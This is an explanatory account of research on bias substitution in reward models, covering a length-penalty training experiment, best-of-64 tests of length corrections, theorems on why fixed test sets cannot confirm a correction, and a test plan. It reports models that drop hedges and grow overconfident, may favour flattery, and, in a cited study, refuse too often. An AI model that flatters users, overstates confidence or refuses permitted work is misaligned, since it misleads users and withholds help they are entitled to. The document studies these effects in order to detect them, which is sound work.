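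The researchers then tested the models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions without answer options. The models also gave a probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was correct.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
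| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called it a success. But the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty was the cause.

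The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. With four runs, the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is 0.29 to 0.52.

Training without a penalty made responses 12 tokens longer. A penalty of 4 brought them back to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy at that setting were small enough to be due to chance. The clear damage came with a penalty of 8, which overcorrected and made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training.

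Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution: correcting for one feature pushes the model toward another that the judge rewards. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model trained to be brief may drop its hedges. The researchers didn't check whether this reward model scores more confident answers higher when length is the same. The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which might come from a strong penalty damaging free-form answers in some other way. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

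A developer can't assume the pressure will always move to confidence. The paper cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with a similar penalty became overcautious and refused too often. The pressure could also move to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, so a preference for brevity could favour flattery. However, an AI judge decided which answers took the person's side, and the rate at which models gave up correct answers under pushback didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

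### Two length corrections under best-of-64

The same paper tested two published corrections for length without training a model. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best answer with and without the corrections.

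With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives these within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The length-controlled win rates compare the answers chosen after the correction with those chosen before it.

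| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting the curve | Win rate | After removing the direction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
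| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve reversed the bias in all three Skywork models. If answers to the same prompt vary in length by 100 words, then under the formula $\rho\,s\,m_n$, best-of-64 with the Qwen3 8B version would add about 15 words before the correction and remove about 32 after it. On grade-school maths problems, all five correlations were instead positive after the correction. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

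The evidence that the reversal harmed quality is weaker. The win rates after subtracting the curve are all within two points of 50%, and length can still influence a length-controlled win rate. The researchers also used the correction's standard strength, which a developer could tune. Removing the length direction did better overall, but three of the five people who ran this comparison had helped develop that method, so an outside replication would be useful.

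Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough to confirm success, though many of the methods may work well. Five showed quality falling in some setting, two of them only in the best-of-64 test. Twelve reported better outputs but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on output quality.

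### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers often check a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test can't, in general, show whether the correction removed the bias, moved it, or removed something useful.

Suppose each answer's length, confidence and quality are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The judge's score is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three properties are unrelated. The correction appears to work perfectly there, because the new score has no correlation with length and has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, up from 0.58 for the original score.

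Now a developer trains one model on the old score and another on the new one. If the properties are normally distributed under the base policy and $\beta = 1$, the correction changes the average of each property by

$$\text{change in a property} = -\,\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}(\text{length},\ \text{that property}).$$

The table applies this to four base policies. It follows the paper's proof, except that any nonzero correlation between length and confidence has the opposite sign, so that confidence rises as it did in the GRPO experiment.

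| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

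The test set, the judge and the correction are the same in every row, so every statistic computed from them is also the same. Even a perfect measure of the test answers' quality wouldn't change this. The outcome depends on how length, confidence and quality are correlated in the base policy's own answers, which the test set doesn't contain. Shortening the policy's long answers helps if they are mostly padded, but does harm if they are long because they are thorough.

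A developer can measure the changes in quality and in unwanted features directly by sampling answers from the two trained models. According to a second theorem, these changes are enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by these changes, but the theorem is still useful for deciding what to measure.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem shows only that misleading cases exist, so fixed tests can still be useful. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted optimization results fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose which judges to try, but it can't confirm that a correction worked.

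The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the base policy's output. If the test answers come from the base policy and β is known, a developer can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favours answers that the base policy rarely produces.

The theorem covers corrections to the judge's score, including DPO's implicit reward. It doesn't directly cover corrections that change the training data or the DPO loss, such as balancing pairs by length. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem with these corrections but don't prove it separately. The second theorem applies to them because it requires only the trained models' answers.

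That theorem requires a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted features. A bias that moves to a feature outside the list goes undetected. A change also goes undetected if it leaves a feature's average the same, for example if half the answers become much longer and half much shorter. The definition counts any change in an unwanted feature as substitution, even a welcome one such as a drop in flattery, so a developer should also check the direction of the change.

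Tests that use only the order of the scores miss changes in their spread. Doubling every score leaves a judge's accuracy unchanged, but in penalized training it has the same effect as halving β. In the running example, going from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.5$ raises the formatted share at the optimum from 44% to 60%. A correction can change the spread by accident, so developers should report it before and after. Best-of-n and DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers depend only on the order, so the spread doesn't matter for them unless a score threshold decides which pairs to keep.

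### A test plan

The plan below combines the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* with controls for selection. It compares the base policy with four models trained from it. The training sets should be the same size and use the same prompts and candidate answers.

| Model | How to choose its training data | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No further training | – |
| Random control | Random answers, or pairs with random labels | Minus the base policy: effect of training itself |
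| Judge-selected | The original judge | Minus the random control: effect of the judge's choices |
| Corrected | The corrected judge, labels or rule | Minus the judge-selected model: effect of the correction |
| Reference-selected | People, known answers or unit tests | Judge-selected model minus this one: amplification |

Suppose the five models' answers average 200, 205, 260, 215 and 220 words, in the order of the table. Training alone added 5 words, and the judge's choices added another 55. The judge-selected model's answers are 40 words longer than the reference-selected model's, and that difference is amplification. The correction removed 45 words, which is 5 too many. Without the random and reference-selected models, the developer would know only that answers grew by 60 words and then shrank by 45.

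The reference-selected model is the most expensive to build, because people may have to judge thousands of candidate responses. A developer who can't afford it can instead have people choose among the candidates for a few hundred prompts and compare their choices with the judge's. This comparison measures amplification in the selected data, but not in a model trained on that data.

The judge that grades the fine-tuned model should not have selected or written any of its training data, and it should come from a different model family. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so nobody can be sure that two models are unrelated. Unrelated judges can also share a bias, as most of Soumik's judges did for Markdown. The test therefore also needs human ratings or checkable answers. With 400 human comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points. If the original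 judge grades the same pairs, the difference between the win rate it gives the model and the human one shows how much it overrates the model.

A developer should measure several features of the model's responses before and after trying to remove a bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting and refusals are also worth counting, and accuracy tests should include open questions as well as multiple choice. The developer should decide in advance how large a change matters. Testing five independent features at 95% confidence each gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Each model also needs several training runs, since the TriviaQA results varied so much between runs.

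Before training, the developer can run best-of-n on the base policy, sampling 64 answers per prompt and comparing the winners with and without the correction. This takes little compute and can expose a reversed length bias, but it won't show effects that arise only in training, such as the collapse of Qian's essays.

If quality falls after the correction, the developer can repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If they all lower quality, the feature probably gave real information about quality.

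**The test should use at least two base policies from different model families.** The four rows of the theorem's table differ only in the base policy, so a correction that works for a Llama model may harm a Qwen model with the same judge. The developer should report the two results separately, because an average could hide a gain in one model and a loss in the other.
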